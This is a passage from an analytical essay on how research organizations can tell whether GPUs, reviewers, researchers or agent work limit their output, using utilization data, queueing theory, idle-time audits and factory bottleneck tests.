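Sheinberg and colleagues found the opposite problem on Princeton's cluster. Only 29 percent of its arithmetic capacity was in use, yet jobs that needed several GPUs typically waited two days to start. Each job had exclusive use of its GPUs, so other jobs couldn't use any capacity it left idle. Half of the jobs that used a single GPU kept less than 5 percent of that GPU's arithmetic units busy.

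Chips that aren't assigned to any job can also be unusable, a problem engineers call fragmentation. For example, if a job takes two GPUs on an eight-GPU machine, the other six are free, but a job that needs a whole machine can't use them. A hundred machines like this have 600 free GPUs but can't run a job that needs all eight GPUs on one machine.

Li and colleagues found that the share of idle GPUs at Alibaba that a job couldn't use depended on the size of its request. About 5 percent were unusable for a job that needed one GPU and 8 processor cores, compared with 28 percent, or roughly 9,000 GPUs, for a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 cores. In many of these cases, the machine had run out of processor cores. Alibaba regularly moves running jobs together to free whole machines, but 40 percent of tasks are too important to move.

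Large jobs have a further requirement, because their GPUs constantly exchange data. At Alibaba, GPUs connected to the same network switch shared results 27 percent faster than GPUs on different switches, so users often insist on one switch. Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs the idle chips could have run:

| Type of GPU | Jobs that fit anywhere in the cluster | Jobs that fit if each must use one switch |
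|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 0 |
| Nvidia L20 | 14 | 0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 32 | 17 |
| XPU-A (another maker's chip) | 87 | 77 |

A manager would count over a thousand idle A100s, but a researcher who asked for 128 on one switch would get none. The organization could therefore truthfully report plenty of idle chips in the same week that its researchers correctly complained of a shortage.

Available chips can also be the wrong kind. On paper, XPU-A had more memory and faster arithmetic than Nvidia's H20, but it initially reached only 80 percent of the H20's performance on generative AI models. The standard software didn't suit its design, and departments avoided the chip. After engineers rewrote key parts of the software, the number of XPU-A chips requested for high-priority jobs rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. The limit was engineering work, so buying more of these chips would not have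 helped.

A mixture of chips can cause a similar problem in training, because every chip must finish a step before the next step starts. Tom's Hardware, a trade news site, describes an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities of xAI's Colossus 1 cluster, which combines about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. According to the bank, the newest chips had to wait for the oldest, which made the cluster inefficient for training. Anthropic now uses the cluster to run finished models. This is an outsider's explanation of a company's decision, but it is plausible because finished models can run on separate groups of identical chips.

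A chip's memory can be nearly full while its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Alibaba's jobs serving generative models used 94 percent of GPU memory but only 5 percent of the arithmetic units. The idle units could not run another large model because it would not fit in the remaining memory, although a small one might.

Finally, The Information describes training as "bursty", meaning that GPU use spikes and then goes quiet while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. Suppose a team uses all its GPUs for two days, then thinks for eight, and nobody else can use the chips during those eight days. Utilization is 20 percent. If the experiments split up perfectly, doubling the GPUs would shorten the cycle from ten days to nine, so the team would complete 11 percent more cycles in the same time. Unlimited GPUs would shorten it to eight days, a gain of 25 percent. Halving the thinking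 time instead would shorten it to six days, a gain of 67 percent.

Low utilization can be informative when the reason for it is clear. It then puts an upper limit on how much additional chips could help the team as it currently works. But with more chips, the team might work differently, for example by running several lines of experiments at once, and the limit would no longer apply.

### The last job admitted and the first job refused

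The jobs on either side of the cutoff for getting chips are a better guide to whether an organization needs more, because they show the marginal value of compute, which a utilization percentage can't. The least valuable job running shows what the organization would lose with slightly fewer chips. The most valuable job that could start today if it had the chips shows what the organization would gain with slightly more.

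The table compares four organizations that pay $3 per GPU-hour. Each value is how much a job's result is worth to the organization per GPU-hour.

| Organization | Chips allocated | Last job admitted | First job refused | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | $0.50 | $0.40 | Buy no more chips |
| B | 100% | $9 | $8 | Consider buying chips |
| C | 100% | $0.50 | $8 | Swap the jobs |
| D | 70% | $4 | $8, but needs 256 GPUs together | Move jobs to free a large block |

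Organizations A, B and C all report 100 percent utilization, but only B has a good case for more chips. C has enough chips but allocates them badly. D has the lowest utilization of the four, yet a valuable job is waiting there because the free GPUs are scattered. B should also check what else the money could buy. If $3 of a researcher's time would produce more than $8 of value, people are the binding constraint even though more chips would pay for themselves.

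The test mostly requires comparing experiments, which is possible without knowing exactly what each is worth. An organization could take ten of the lowest-priority jobs that ran last month and ten requests that it turned down, hide which were which, and ask experienced researchers from other teams to rank them. If the rejected jobs rank about as high as the ones that ran, and the judges would have wanted to see most of the results, more compute is probably valuable. If the judges wouldn't mind losing the results of the ten that ran, the cluster has room for other work, whatever its utilization. If the rejected jobs clearly rank higher, the organization should change how it allocates chips before it buys more.

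A request counts as refused for lack of chips only if everything else is ready. If the code is unfinished, or nobody will have time to read the results, the job would have waited anyway. By this standard, the three-resource organization refuses no jobs, because every experiment that has a researcher and a reviewer already gets its GPUs.

Job records also leave out many refusals. Alibaba's departments cannot request more GPUs than their quota, so a project that needs more never enters the log. The list of refused jobs should include the larger experiments that researchers dropped without requesting the GPUs. Only interviews can reveal these.

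An organization's attempt to rent out computing capacity can sometimes indicate the value of its marginal job without a test. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers have noticed some AI start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity. Such a company probably expects less from its next internal job than from the rent, although it may just need the cash.

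At Nvidia, the outside price has the opposite effect. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint is that its limits on GPU use are too low. The jobs Nvidia refuses may be quite valuable, but it can sell the chips to customers who also want more of them. To give the team another GPU, Nvidia has to value the team's next experiment more than the sale.

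## What do queues and backlogs show?

A queue holds jobs that are ready to run but can't start, so it is a better guide than utilization to whether the organization has work for more chips. Utilization figures describe only the jobs that already have chips. Schedulers log when each job arrived and when it started, and the same times can be recorded for code awaiting review or results awaiting analysis. But some shortages leave no queue, and some long queues contain little that anyone needs.

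### Little's law and the effect of load

The basic formula is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items waiting (L) equals the rate at which items arrive (λ) times the average time each one waits (W):

L = λ × W

If 50 jobs arrive a day and 200 are waiting on average, the average wait is four days, however long the jobs take and whatever order they run in. This relationship, Little's law, is useful when nobody has recorded the waits. For example, if a team has 60 code changes awaiting review and 20 new ones arrive each day, a change waits three days on average.

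This only works if the queue is roughly stable. If 24 changes arrive each day and reviewers finish 20, the backlog grows by 4 a day, and each new change waits longer than the last.

Waits also depend on the load, ρ, which is the work that arrives as a share of the work that the server can do. The "server" is whatever does the work, such as a chip or a reviewer. In the simplest queue, one server handles jobs that arrive at random times and vary randomly in length, and the average wait is

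ρ / (1 − ρ) job lengths.

At 80 percent load the average wait is 4 job lengths, and at 95 percent it is 19, so about 19 percent more work makes the wait almost five times as long. This happens because a server can't save idle time for later. When several jobs arrive together, a queue forms, and a server with little slack takes a long time to clear it.

Irregular arrivals lengthen the wait. John Kingman's 1961 approximation multiplies the formula above by (a² + s²)/2, where a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and s is the same ratio for job lengths. Both are 1 in the simplest queue. If everyone submits just before a conference deadline and a rises to 3, the factor is 5, and the average wait at 80 percent load is 20 job lengths instead of 4. The organization could shorten that wait by spreading out submissions, without buying anything.

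All the jobs in these examples still finish. More chips would shorten the wait but wouldn't increase the number of jobs completed, unless people responded by submitting more. How much a wait slows a researcher down depends on what they can do in the meantime. Someone who has to run five one-day experiments in a row, each after a two-day wait, takes 15 days instead of 5. Someone with three unrelated projects can work on another one and may lose very little time.

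### Why small jobs start at once and large ones wait for days

Jobs wait much less for a large pool of interchangeable chips than for a single chip that is equally busy, because in a large pool some job is usually about to finish. The table shows waits calculated with the many-server version of the formula, for jobs that need one chip each.

| Load | Average wait, 1 chip | Average wait, 10 chips | Average wait, 100 chips |
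|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 job lengths | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

*Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) compared waits predicted by this kind of formula with real waits in Kueue, a widely used program for queuing jobs on shared clusters. The formula consistently overestimated waits at moderate loads.

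Alibaba's cluster had very short waits in 2025, even though 93 percent of its GPUs were allocated. Li and colleagues report a median wait of one second. Among high-priority tasks, 90 percent started within 101 seconds, while the longest tenth ran for at least 24 hours. Waits were short partly because the pool is large, but also because high-priority jobs can evict others and quotas keep some demand out of the queue.

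A job that needs thousands of chips at once can wait much longer than a small one. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, of which 9,500 are busy with small jobs that last 100 hours on average, and a new job needs 4,000 chips together. If the scheduler gives each freed chip to the next small job, only about 500 chips are free at any time, and the large job may never start. The scheduler therefore has to leave freed chips idle until 4,000 are available. If job lengths vary randomly as in the formula, this takes about 46 hours, during which nearly a quarter of the cluster is idle on average. A one-chip job that arrived before the scheduler began holding chips would have started immediately.

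Even modest requests for several GPUs can wait much longer than single-GPU jobs. On Princeton's cluster, jobs that needed several GPUs had a median wait of two days, while Sheinberg and colleagues found a median of nearly two hours for jobs that needed one.

Fragmentation makes large jobs wait longer. In a 90-minute window simulated in *COMPASS-ABS (2026)*, six practical scheduling methods all left the job at the head of the queue blocked. Over 90 percent of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 empty eight-GPU machines, and only 20 to 30 were empty. The paper's own method, which moves running jobs, cut the blocked time to about ten minutes. Kunkerkar distinguishes requests whose wait an operator can bound from requests whose wait has no finite bound until someone reconfigures the cluster. If a request of the second kind waits for weeks, that does not necessarily mean the organization has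 too few chips.

### What to record

An organization that wants to learn from its queue needs a few facts about each job:

- when the user submitted it, when it started and when it ended
- how many chips it needed, of what kind, and whether they had to be close together
- its priority, its user and its team
- the run time the user requested and the actual run time
- whether the user cancelled it before it started

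The organization should report waits separately by job size, priority and team, because one average over all jobs mostly reflects the small ones. The University of Chicago's *Responsiveness*, a page in a dashboard for a shared cluster, recommends the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile. If the median is five minutes but the 99th percentile is twelve hours, users find the cluster unpredictable and therefore rent chips from a cloud company.

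A few users can dominate these figures. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, studied Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, during one week in October 2025 and another in March 2026. In every part of the machine, 80 percent of users accounted for less than 10 percent of the total waiting time. The study also looked for bursts, in which one user submits many identical jobs within five minutes. Fewer than 150 large bursts, each with over 100 jobs, made up more than half of all jobs. Within large bursts, a job's wait usually rose steadily with its place in the burst, which suggests that the scheduler was slowing down bulk submissions to stop one account from taking over the machine.

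Suppose one user submits 200 one-hour jobs, and the scheduler runs at most ten at a time. Another 50 users submit one job each, and all of these start immediately. The average wait over the 250 jobs is 7.6 hours and the median is 7 hours, but 50 of the 51 users didn't wait at all. The organization should also count how many people waited and find out whether a per-user limit caused the wait.

After Garénaux and Bodin removed the large bursts in which waits rose steadily, the median wait was about 45 seconds. In October, 37 percent of the remaining jobs on the section with Nvidia H100s started within 45 seconds, although that section was over 90 percent occupied on average. On a section with older V100s, average occupancy was 61 percent when jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived, and 89 percent when the others did. The load formula predicts that waits lengthen as occupancy rises, but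 the two weeks differed a lot, so a single week is a poor guide to a year.

An organization can also measure its queue in days of work by adding up the GPU-hours requested by all waiting jobs and dividing by the GPU-hours the cluster delivers in a day. This estimate can be inaccurate because, as *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) points out, people request a maximum run time rather than the one they expect. At Princeton, only about a fifth of requested run times were within a factor of two of the actual ones, and about a third of jobs hit their time limit. An organization can correct for this by multiplying each team's requests by the fraction of requested time that the team's past jobs used.

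Cancelled jobs are hard to interpret without asking users why they cancelled. The wait may have made the experiment useless, in which case the queue held back research, or the user may have learned the answer another way and no longer needed the job.

### Requests against grants

Shared computing programs have a slower kind of queue, in which researchers apply for computing time, which a committee divides among them. The usual measure is the oversubscription ratio, the amount requested divided by the amount available. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that more than 60 government and university projects applied through one scheme at an Australian center, requesting 1.6 times the available CPU capacity and 1.4 times the available GPU capacity.

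Other programs publish figures that don't convert as easily. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program awards time on supercomputers at national laboratories. For 2024 it received 108 proposals for over 103.5 million node-hours (one machine for one hour) and made awards to 75 projects, or 69 percent, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. The shortage could be much larger than the rejections suggest, because a committee can approve a project but give it less time than it asked for. The size of an award doesn't reveal this either. INCITE (2026) gave one astronomy project 470,000 node-hours on the Frontier supercomputer for 2026, but we can't tell from that figure whether the team got all the time it wanted.

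Capacity figures have a similar weakness. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to allocate for 2025–26 on a platform that serves more than 20,000 researchers. That is less than one unit per researcher, but many researchers may not need GPUs. An outsider needs to know how much was requested, available and granted, ideally over several years and with GPUs counted separately.

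### Hidden and inflated demand

People change their behavior when waits are long. At Princeton, 95 percent of jobs were requests for a single GPU, and Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that long waits for larger requests may have pushed users toward small ones. If so, those waits were part of the reason the queue for large jobs was short.

When an organization buys more chips, this hidden demand can reappear. Suppose 50 jobs arrive a day and wait four days, so 200 are waiting. The organization doubles its chips, and researchers start submitting jobs they had held back. Arrivals rise to 100 a day, and the wait returns to four days. By Little's law, 400 jobs are now waiting. The queue is twice as long, though the organization is completing twice as many jobs and the wait is the same as before. Queue length is therefore a bad way to judge the purchase. The number of extra jobs completed is a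 better one, provided that someone wanted the results.

Demand can also look larger than it is, particularly if compute is free to the people who request it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot offers researchers free computing time, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* mention no upper limit on a request. Applicants who expect a committee to cut their request have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose three teams each need 100,000 GPU-hours and the program has 200,000. They ask for what they need, the ratio of hours requested to hours available is 1.5, and each team gets two thirds of its request. The next year each team asks for 150,000, so that two thirds will be enough. The ratio rises to 2.25 and each team gets 66,667 hours again, although nobody's need has changed.

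Deadlines can distort demand as well. Garénaux and Bodin think the end of an allocation period may have raised the load on Jean Zay in the weeks they studied. Researchers with hours left may then run experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

A queue may also consist mostly of weak ideas, especially if AI agents submit jobs overnight. One way to check is to count how many of the jobs that finished last month after waiting more than a day had results that anyone looked at, and how many changed what a team did next. Another is to give owners until the end of the week to resubmit the waiting jobs they still want, and not to count the rest as evidence of a shortage.

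### Queues for people

The load formula applies to a reviewer as well as to a chip. Suppose one person reviews all of a team's code, spends two hours on the average review, and sets aside a fixed block of time each week for reviewing. At 80 percent load, a change waits about eight hours of that reviewing time. If AI tools raise the number of changes by 19 percent, the load reaches 95 percent and the wait is 38 hours. With 25 percent more changes, the load reaches 100 percent and the wait grows without limit.

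AI agents make this situation more likely because they add output faster than an organization can add people to check it. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, if a person needed two hours to check each day of agent work, checking would take more than six hours of every eight-hour day. In practice, people check some of the agents' work lightly or not at all, and agents check some of each other's work.

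Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck. One scientist expects to start the day by reviewing what agents did overnight. This is a forecast, and measured waiting times would be better evidence. The CircleCI report found that developers wrote code faster while less of it reached production. A backlog of unreviewed changes could explain this, but so could code failing its tests.

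A team can measure its review delays from the dates in its code repository. It should separate the time a change waits for a reviewer from the time the reviewer waits for the author to reply, since only the first points to a shortage of reviewers. It should also record how long each review took. If the queue shrinks while the typical review time falls from an hour to three minutes, reviewers have probably stopped reading closely, and the shortage of review is now causing mistakes instead of delays.

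Results awaiting analysis are harder to count because nobody submits them to a queue. Dividing the number of finished experiments that no one has opened or written up by the number that finish each week gives a rough estimate of how many weeks a result waits, on average, for someone to look at it. This follows from Little's law, as long as the backlog isn't growing.

### Hypotheses awaiting a test

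The largest survey to ask about a research backlog covers science in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, most of which they put back into research.

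*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. How long checking takes depends on the field. Formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is right, but scientists have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function.

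These answers fit a simple account in which AI made hypotheses easier to generate while testing stayed about as slow as before, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. They said whether their backlogs had grown, but not by how much. Adding an idea to a backlog also takes almost no effort, much like joining a queue for free chips. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

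If a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, it has to choose among them, and its judgment may limit its output as much as its capacity does. As with the team that chose its GPU experiments badly, better choices could help as much as doubling capacity. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so as a backlog grows, a larger share of it may be ideas that wouldn't teach anyone much.

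### Which pile points to the constraint

Research organizations often have several backlogs at once, and the largest isn't necessarily the one that matters. Take the three-resource organization after AI tools have halved the researcher time per experiment. Researchers can now prepare 160 experiments a month, the GPUs can run 100, and reviewers can check 90. If reviewers check the results after each run, two piles grow every month:

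| Stage | Monthly capacity | Work that arrives | Growth of the pile in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Reviewing results | 90 | 100 | 10 |

After half a year, 360 experiments are waiting for GPUs and 60 for review. If a manager responded to the larger backlog by buying GPUs, output would stay at 90 reviewed experiments a month, because the extra runs would just wait for review. Adding reviewers could raise output to 100 a month, at which point GPUs would become the limit.

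In a sequence like this, the constraint is the stage with the last pile of waiting work that keeps growing, because every later stage has spare capacity. The evidence is clearest when a later stage lacks work. If the same reviewers checked plans before the run instead, 70 unreviewed plans would pile up every month while 10,000 GPU-hours went unused, and it would be obvious that buying GPUs wouldn't help.

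A pile that stays the same size is much weaker evidence of a bottleneck. Factories keep some parts in front of the slowest machine so that it never runs out of work, and a lab may want a few weeks of good experiments ready for its cluster for the same reason. In research, the same person may also design experiments, analyze the results and then design more. If unread results are piling up while that person keeps launching new runs, a week without launches might clear the pile, with no need for another analyst or more chips.

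## What does an idle-time audit find?

An idle-time audit looks for resources that are waiting for work. The auditor records each time a chip, person or AI agent is idle and what it was waiting for. The reasons for the idle time matter more than the number of hours. If a cluster is idle for 30 hours a week, the organization has some spare chips. But if there was no finished code to run in 25 of those hours, the organization is probably short of coding time, and more chips would mostly add to the idle hours.

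### What idle chips were waiting for

Nvidia audited the research clusters it operates by matching each GPU's activity readings with the scheduler's list of which job held it. It counted a job as idle only after a full hour with no GPU activity, because healthy jobs also pause to download software, load data or save their progress.

The table's first column lists the recurring causes Nvidia found. The other two columns are an interpretation of what each cause could mean for someone looking for the constraint.

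| Why the GPU was idle | What was missing | Resource that may be short |
|---|---|---|
| The job processed data and never used its GPU | A machine without GPUs | Ordinary processors |
| The job reserved a whole machine but used only some of its GPUs | A correct setting | None |
| The job was stuck | Someone to notice | Monitoring, or researchers' time |
| Software or data was still downloading | A faster connection | Storage or network |
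| A researcher had left an interactive session open | The researcher | Researchers' time, or none |

Nvidia gave researchers a portal that shows how their jobs use GPUs, and it wrote several tools to manage those jobs. One ends jobs that stay idle too long, though users can adjust the limit for jobs with predictable pauses. Another catches jobs that reserve a whole machine but use only part of it. A third cancels long chains of queued follow-up jobs that users no longer need. These chains also make demand look higher than it is.

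At Nvidia, idle waste fell from about 5.5 percent to about 1 percent. If these are shares of all GPU time, the same drop in a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would free the equivalent of 450 chips. Nvidia made several changes, so it's unclear from the figures which ones worked, but the company believes people changed their behavior just from seeing the numbers.

The one-hour rule misses a lot of idle time. A job that repeatedly computes for 10 minutes and then waits 50 minutes for data is idle 83 percent of the time but never counts as idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes counting a machine as idle after 30 minutes below 5 percent utilization, which would catch this job. Nvidia considers jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently a more common problem than jobs that don't use them at all.

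Auditors should again count hours instead of jobs. On Princeton's cluster, 18 percent of jobs never used their GPUs, but Sheinberg and colleagues found that these jobs held only 2.8 percent of the reserved GPU time. About three quarters of that time belonged to jobs longer than eight hours, which were 0.6 percent of all jobs. An auditor could ask the owners of those long jobs what happened and ignore the rest.

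Many owners won't know. *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters* (Kaczmarski, Narębski and Przymus, 2026) reports a survey of users of a cluster at Warsaw University of Technology, with 33 valid responses from 50 people. Although the queues were often congested, only 29 percent often checked how much their jobs used the GPUs, and 47 percent rarely or never did. Many assumed that the scheduler ensured efficiency. Most said they would change their settings if someone detected a problem. The survey is small, and people may not do what they say, but it suggests that interviews miss this kind of waste because researchers who have never looked at their GPU use will sincerely report a shortage of GPUs.

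Users also can't easily see chips left idle by quotas. *DeepShare* (2026) followed a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. The university had divided it into 12 parts with fixed monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas with daytime bursts of jobs, and further jobs then queued while GPUs elsewhere stood idle. Average use of the arithmetic units was 19.8 percent. An auditor who looks into why the chips were idle will find that a rule was the cause, as with the badly set quota in the first section.

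### What people were waiting for

People don't have activity meters as chips do, so the usual tool is a time diary in which they note what they did and what stopped them. In *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, Bradac, Perry and Votta reconstructed one from the log books and notebooks of a lead engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, covering 30 months of work on a single feature. They assigned each day one task and one state, either a kind of progress or a kind of waiting.

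The engineer appeared to spend about 60 percent of the time waiting. But two thirds of that was recorded as "waiting, other", much of which turned out to be training, vacations and work on other projects. Waits with a known cause took up only about 20 percent of the time. Almost half of those were for reviews, which sometimes lasted four to seven days in a row. Bradac and colleagues then added a separate category for not working on the project, so that vacations would no longer count as delays.

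In *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) had 13 developers fill in a diary every day for a year, which took most of them five to ten minutes a day. Observers followed some of the developers to check the entries. One diary had a single entry, design work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., but the observer noted 13 activities that day, with about five hours of design. Diaries are no use for counting interruptions, but the team concluded that they are accurate for large blocks of time.

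The developers also switched to another project when something blocked them, so they were rarely idle even when their projects were. An auditor therefore needs a second record that lists, for each project, the hours when no person or chip was working on it, and why. If the audit covers only people, an organization with many half-finished projects will look fully busy.

Some of this information is available without a diary. Calendars show meetings and absences, and code repositories show the dates of reviews. *The Work Life of Developers* (2017) used software to monitor the computers of 20 professional developers for an average of 11 workdays and found that they switched often between a wide variety of activities. Such software can record that someone stopped typing but not whether they were stuck, thinking or at lunch.

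Some waits that look alike have different causes. *Why am I Waiting* (2022) sorts the waits in business records into five kinds, which apply well to code review:

- contention, when the reviewer is busy with requests that came earlier
- prioritization, when the reviewer takes other requests first
- batching, when the reviewer saves up requests and handles them together
- unavailability, when the reviewer is off work
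- outside factors, such as waiting for another company

Only contention for reviewers clearly indicates a shortage of them. If requests wait because a team reviews code only on Thursdays, the team can also review on Mondays instead of adding reviewers.

### Which waits delayed the project

Like the chip queue in the earlier example of a late project, a long wait may not have delayed anything. To find out, the auditor can rebuild one project's timeline and look for the longest chain of steps that depended on each other, which project managers call the critical path. Suppose a project took 19 working days:

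| Step | Days | Could start after |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | 1–3 | |
| Wait for approval of the dataset | 4–9 | Plan |
| Prepare the data | 10–11 | Approval |
| Write the code | 4–7 | Plan |
| Wait for code review | 8–10 | Code |
| Wait for chips | 12 | Data and reviewed code |
| Run the experiment | 13–16 | Chips |
| Analyze the results | 17–19 | Run |

The auditor starts at the last step and works backward, asking what each step waited for. The analysis waited for the run, the run waited for chips, and the chip request waited for the data, which were ready a day after the code. The data waited for approval, and approval waited for the plan. Code review is not on this chain, so an instant review alone would have saved no time. An instant approval alone would have saved only one day, because the run would then have waited for the review. Instant review and instant approval together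 would have saved four days. The chip queue added one day.

Bradac and colleagues make the same point about their engineer's feature, which combined hardware and software. If the hardware work takes longest, cutting the waits in the software work won't bring the finish date forward.

### What agents were waiting for

Coding agents record the time of every request, tool call and result, so an auditor can reconstruct their sessions without asking developers to keep a diary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Pauses between a person's requests made up 92 percent of the time that sessions were open. Much of this came from sessions left open for hours or days, and capping each pause at one hour lowered the share to 64 percent. Neither figure measures how much people delayed the agents,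 since a developer might have been reading the answer or gone home.

While agents were working on a request, tools took about 60 percent of the time and the model about 40 percent. The logs contain less information about waiting for human approval. For Codex, the tool's own running time did not explain about 19 percent of the time between calling a tool and getting its result. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain the longest of these gaps, but starting programs and passing results back also take time. Approval can therefore account for at most a fifth of the tool time in those records.

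*Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents spent four days trying to improve an already trained model. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6 percent reasoning, while GPUs waited for an agent less than 1 percent of the time. Faster agents would have helped very little. More GPUs might have helped if the agents could have run more experiments in parallel, but not if each experiment depended on the last.

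The GPUs were much less busy in *ComputeWise* (2026), which gave research tasks to eight models from leading companies and simulated the GPUs by replaying recorded runs. Without help, the models left their GPUs idle for 26 percent of the time and used another 22 percent for work that the answer didn't need. An idle-time audit would find the idle time but count the unneeded work as productive.

The waits differ again on shorter tasks. In the coding tasks studied by *AgentCgroup* (2026), which lasted 5 to 11 minutes, starting the agent and its software environment took 31 to 48 percent of the time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured only model and tool time on several benchmarks, and the model took 71 to 98 percent of that time. An organization can't assume its own percentages will match these, but it can calculate them from logs it already has.

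An idle agent also matters less than an idle person. Athanor's agents use no tokens while they wait, so leaving a hundred of them waiting costs almost nothing. Their waits are useful as evidence about the chips.

### The factory tests

Factories have the same problem, since any machine on a line can leave another idle. *Bottlenecks in serial production lines* (Kuo, Lim and Meerkov, 1996) defines the bottleneck as the machine whose speed has the largest effect on the output of the whole line. This is close to defining a binding constraint by its marginal value, and it has the same drawback, because nobody can observe these effects directly on a running line. The paper's method finds the bottleneck using only the time that machines spend blocked and starved.

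A machine is blocked when it has finished a part but the space in front of the next machine is full. It is starved when it has no parts to work on. Parts pile up before a bottleneck and run out after it, so machines upstream tend to be blocked and machines downstream tend to be starved.

*Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework*, by Biller, Li and colleagues, gives the full test. For each pair of neighboring machines, the engineer compares how often the earlier one is blocked with how often the later one is starved. If blocking is more frequent, the engineer draws an arrow from the earlier machine to the later one. If starving is more frequent, the arrow points the other way. The machine with no arrow leaving it is the bottleneck.

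Sometimes several machines have no arrow leaving them. The main bottleneck is then the one with the highest severity,

S = |ST(next) − BL| + |ST − BL(previous)|,

where BL and ST are the shares of time that a machine is blocked and starved. The first and last machines have only one neighbor and so only one of the two terms.

*Shifting Bottleneck Detection* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2002) uses a simpler record. It counts a machine as active whenever it could be making others wait, including when it is under repair, and as inactive when it is blocked or starved. At any moment, the bottleneck is the machine with the longest unbroken active period. When one such period overlaps with the next, the bottleneck is shifting between the two machines. A 2001 version of the method compared only the average length of active periods, so it could not follow these shifts.

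In one simulation, four machines handled parts in sequence. The third was slightly slower than the others and was busy 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the rest. It was the bottleneck 62 percent of the time, either alone or while the bottleneck was shifting between machines. The first machine was the bottleneck 33 percent of the time and the other two about 23 percent each, although all three were equally busy. Tracking the longest queue made the bottleneck appear to move 27,000 times, compared with 16,000 when tracking active periods. Moving staff after every change would waste a lot of effort.

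The method also doesn't require knowing the order of the machines, which is convenient for research, where the order is often unclear.

### One week of a four-stage team

Suppose a team has one person who plans experiments, one who writes code, a block of chips available 40 hours a week, and one person who analyzes results. At most two pieces of work can wait between stages, so a stage has to stop when the next one falls behind. This week the team finished ten experiments.

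| Stage | Hours working | Hours blocked | Hours starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Code | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Runs | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 24 | 0 | 16 |

Code and runs were busy 90 and 85 percent of the time, a gap too small to conclude much from one week of data, but the waits are clearer. Ideas was blocked for 20 hours and code was starved for 3, so the arrow between them points from ideas to code. Code was blocked for 1 hour and runs was starved for 5, so the next arrow points from runs to code. The last arrow points from analysis to runs. Code is the only stage with no arrow leaving it, so it is the constraint.

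The coder was idle for four hours, one blocked and three starved. More chips could recover only the blocked hour, which would add at most 0.3 experiments a week because each experiment takes 3.6 hours of coding. Recovering the starved hours would add up to 0.8 experiments, and the team might do that just by keeping a finished plan in reserve, since the planner was idle half the week. Ten percent more coding time would add about one experiment.

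Active periods give the same answer if the coder was starved on Monday morning, blocked in the last hour of Friday and busy in between, while the chips ran out of work for an hour every day. The coder's longest active period is then 36 working hours, and the chips' is about seven. The auditor should not count evenings as the end of a period, just as Roser and colleagues count a worker's scheduled breaks as active time.

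### How research differs from a production line

The limit of two waiting pieces in this example is artificial. A folder of ideas never fills up, so a planner can keep adding to it after the coder has fallen behind, and no stage is ever blocked. The blocked column is then not useful, and the auditor has to look at which piles of waiting work are growing. A team could set a limit for a month to make the test work, provided that people record when they are blocked instead of starting something else.

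If the analysis turns up a bug, the experiment goes back to the coder. Suppose this happened to two of the ten experiments above. Then more than seven hours of coding and almost seven hours of chip time went into faulty runs, though the table lists all of it as work. In that case, a better check before each run might help more than extra coding time.

Biller and colleagues show that the arrow test fails on loops like this. They studied lines where defective parts go to a repair section and then rejoin the main line. The engineer has to apply the test to four overlapping sections and then compare the candidate bottlenecks, for example by speeding each one up slightly. In 100,000 simulated lines, the true bottleneck was one of these candidates over 90 percent of the time. The bottleneck also moved when only quality changed. In one line with 80 percent good parts, the bottleneck was a repair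 machine, but at 85, 90 and 95 percent it was a different main-line machine each time. A research team that starts making fewer mistakes could find that its constraint has moved, even if it has added no people or chips.

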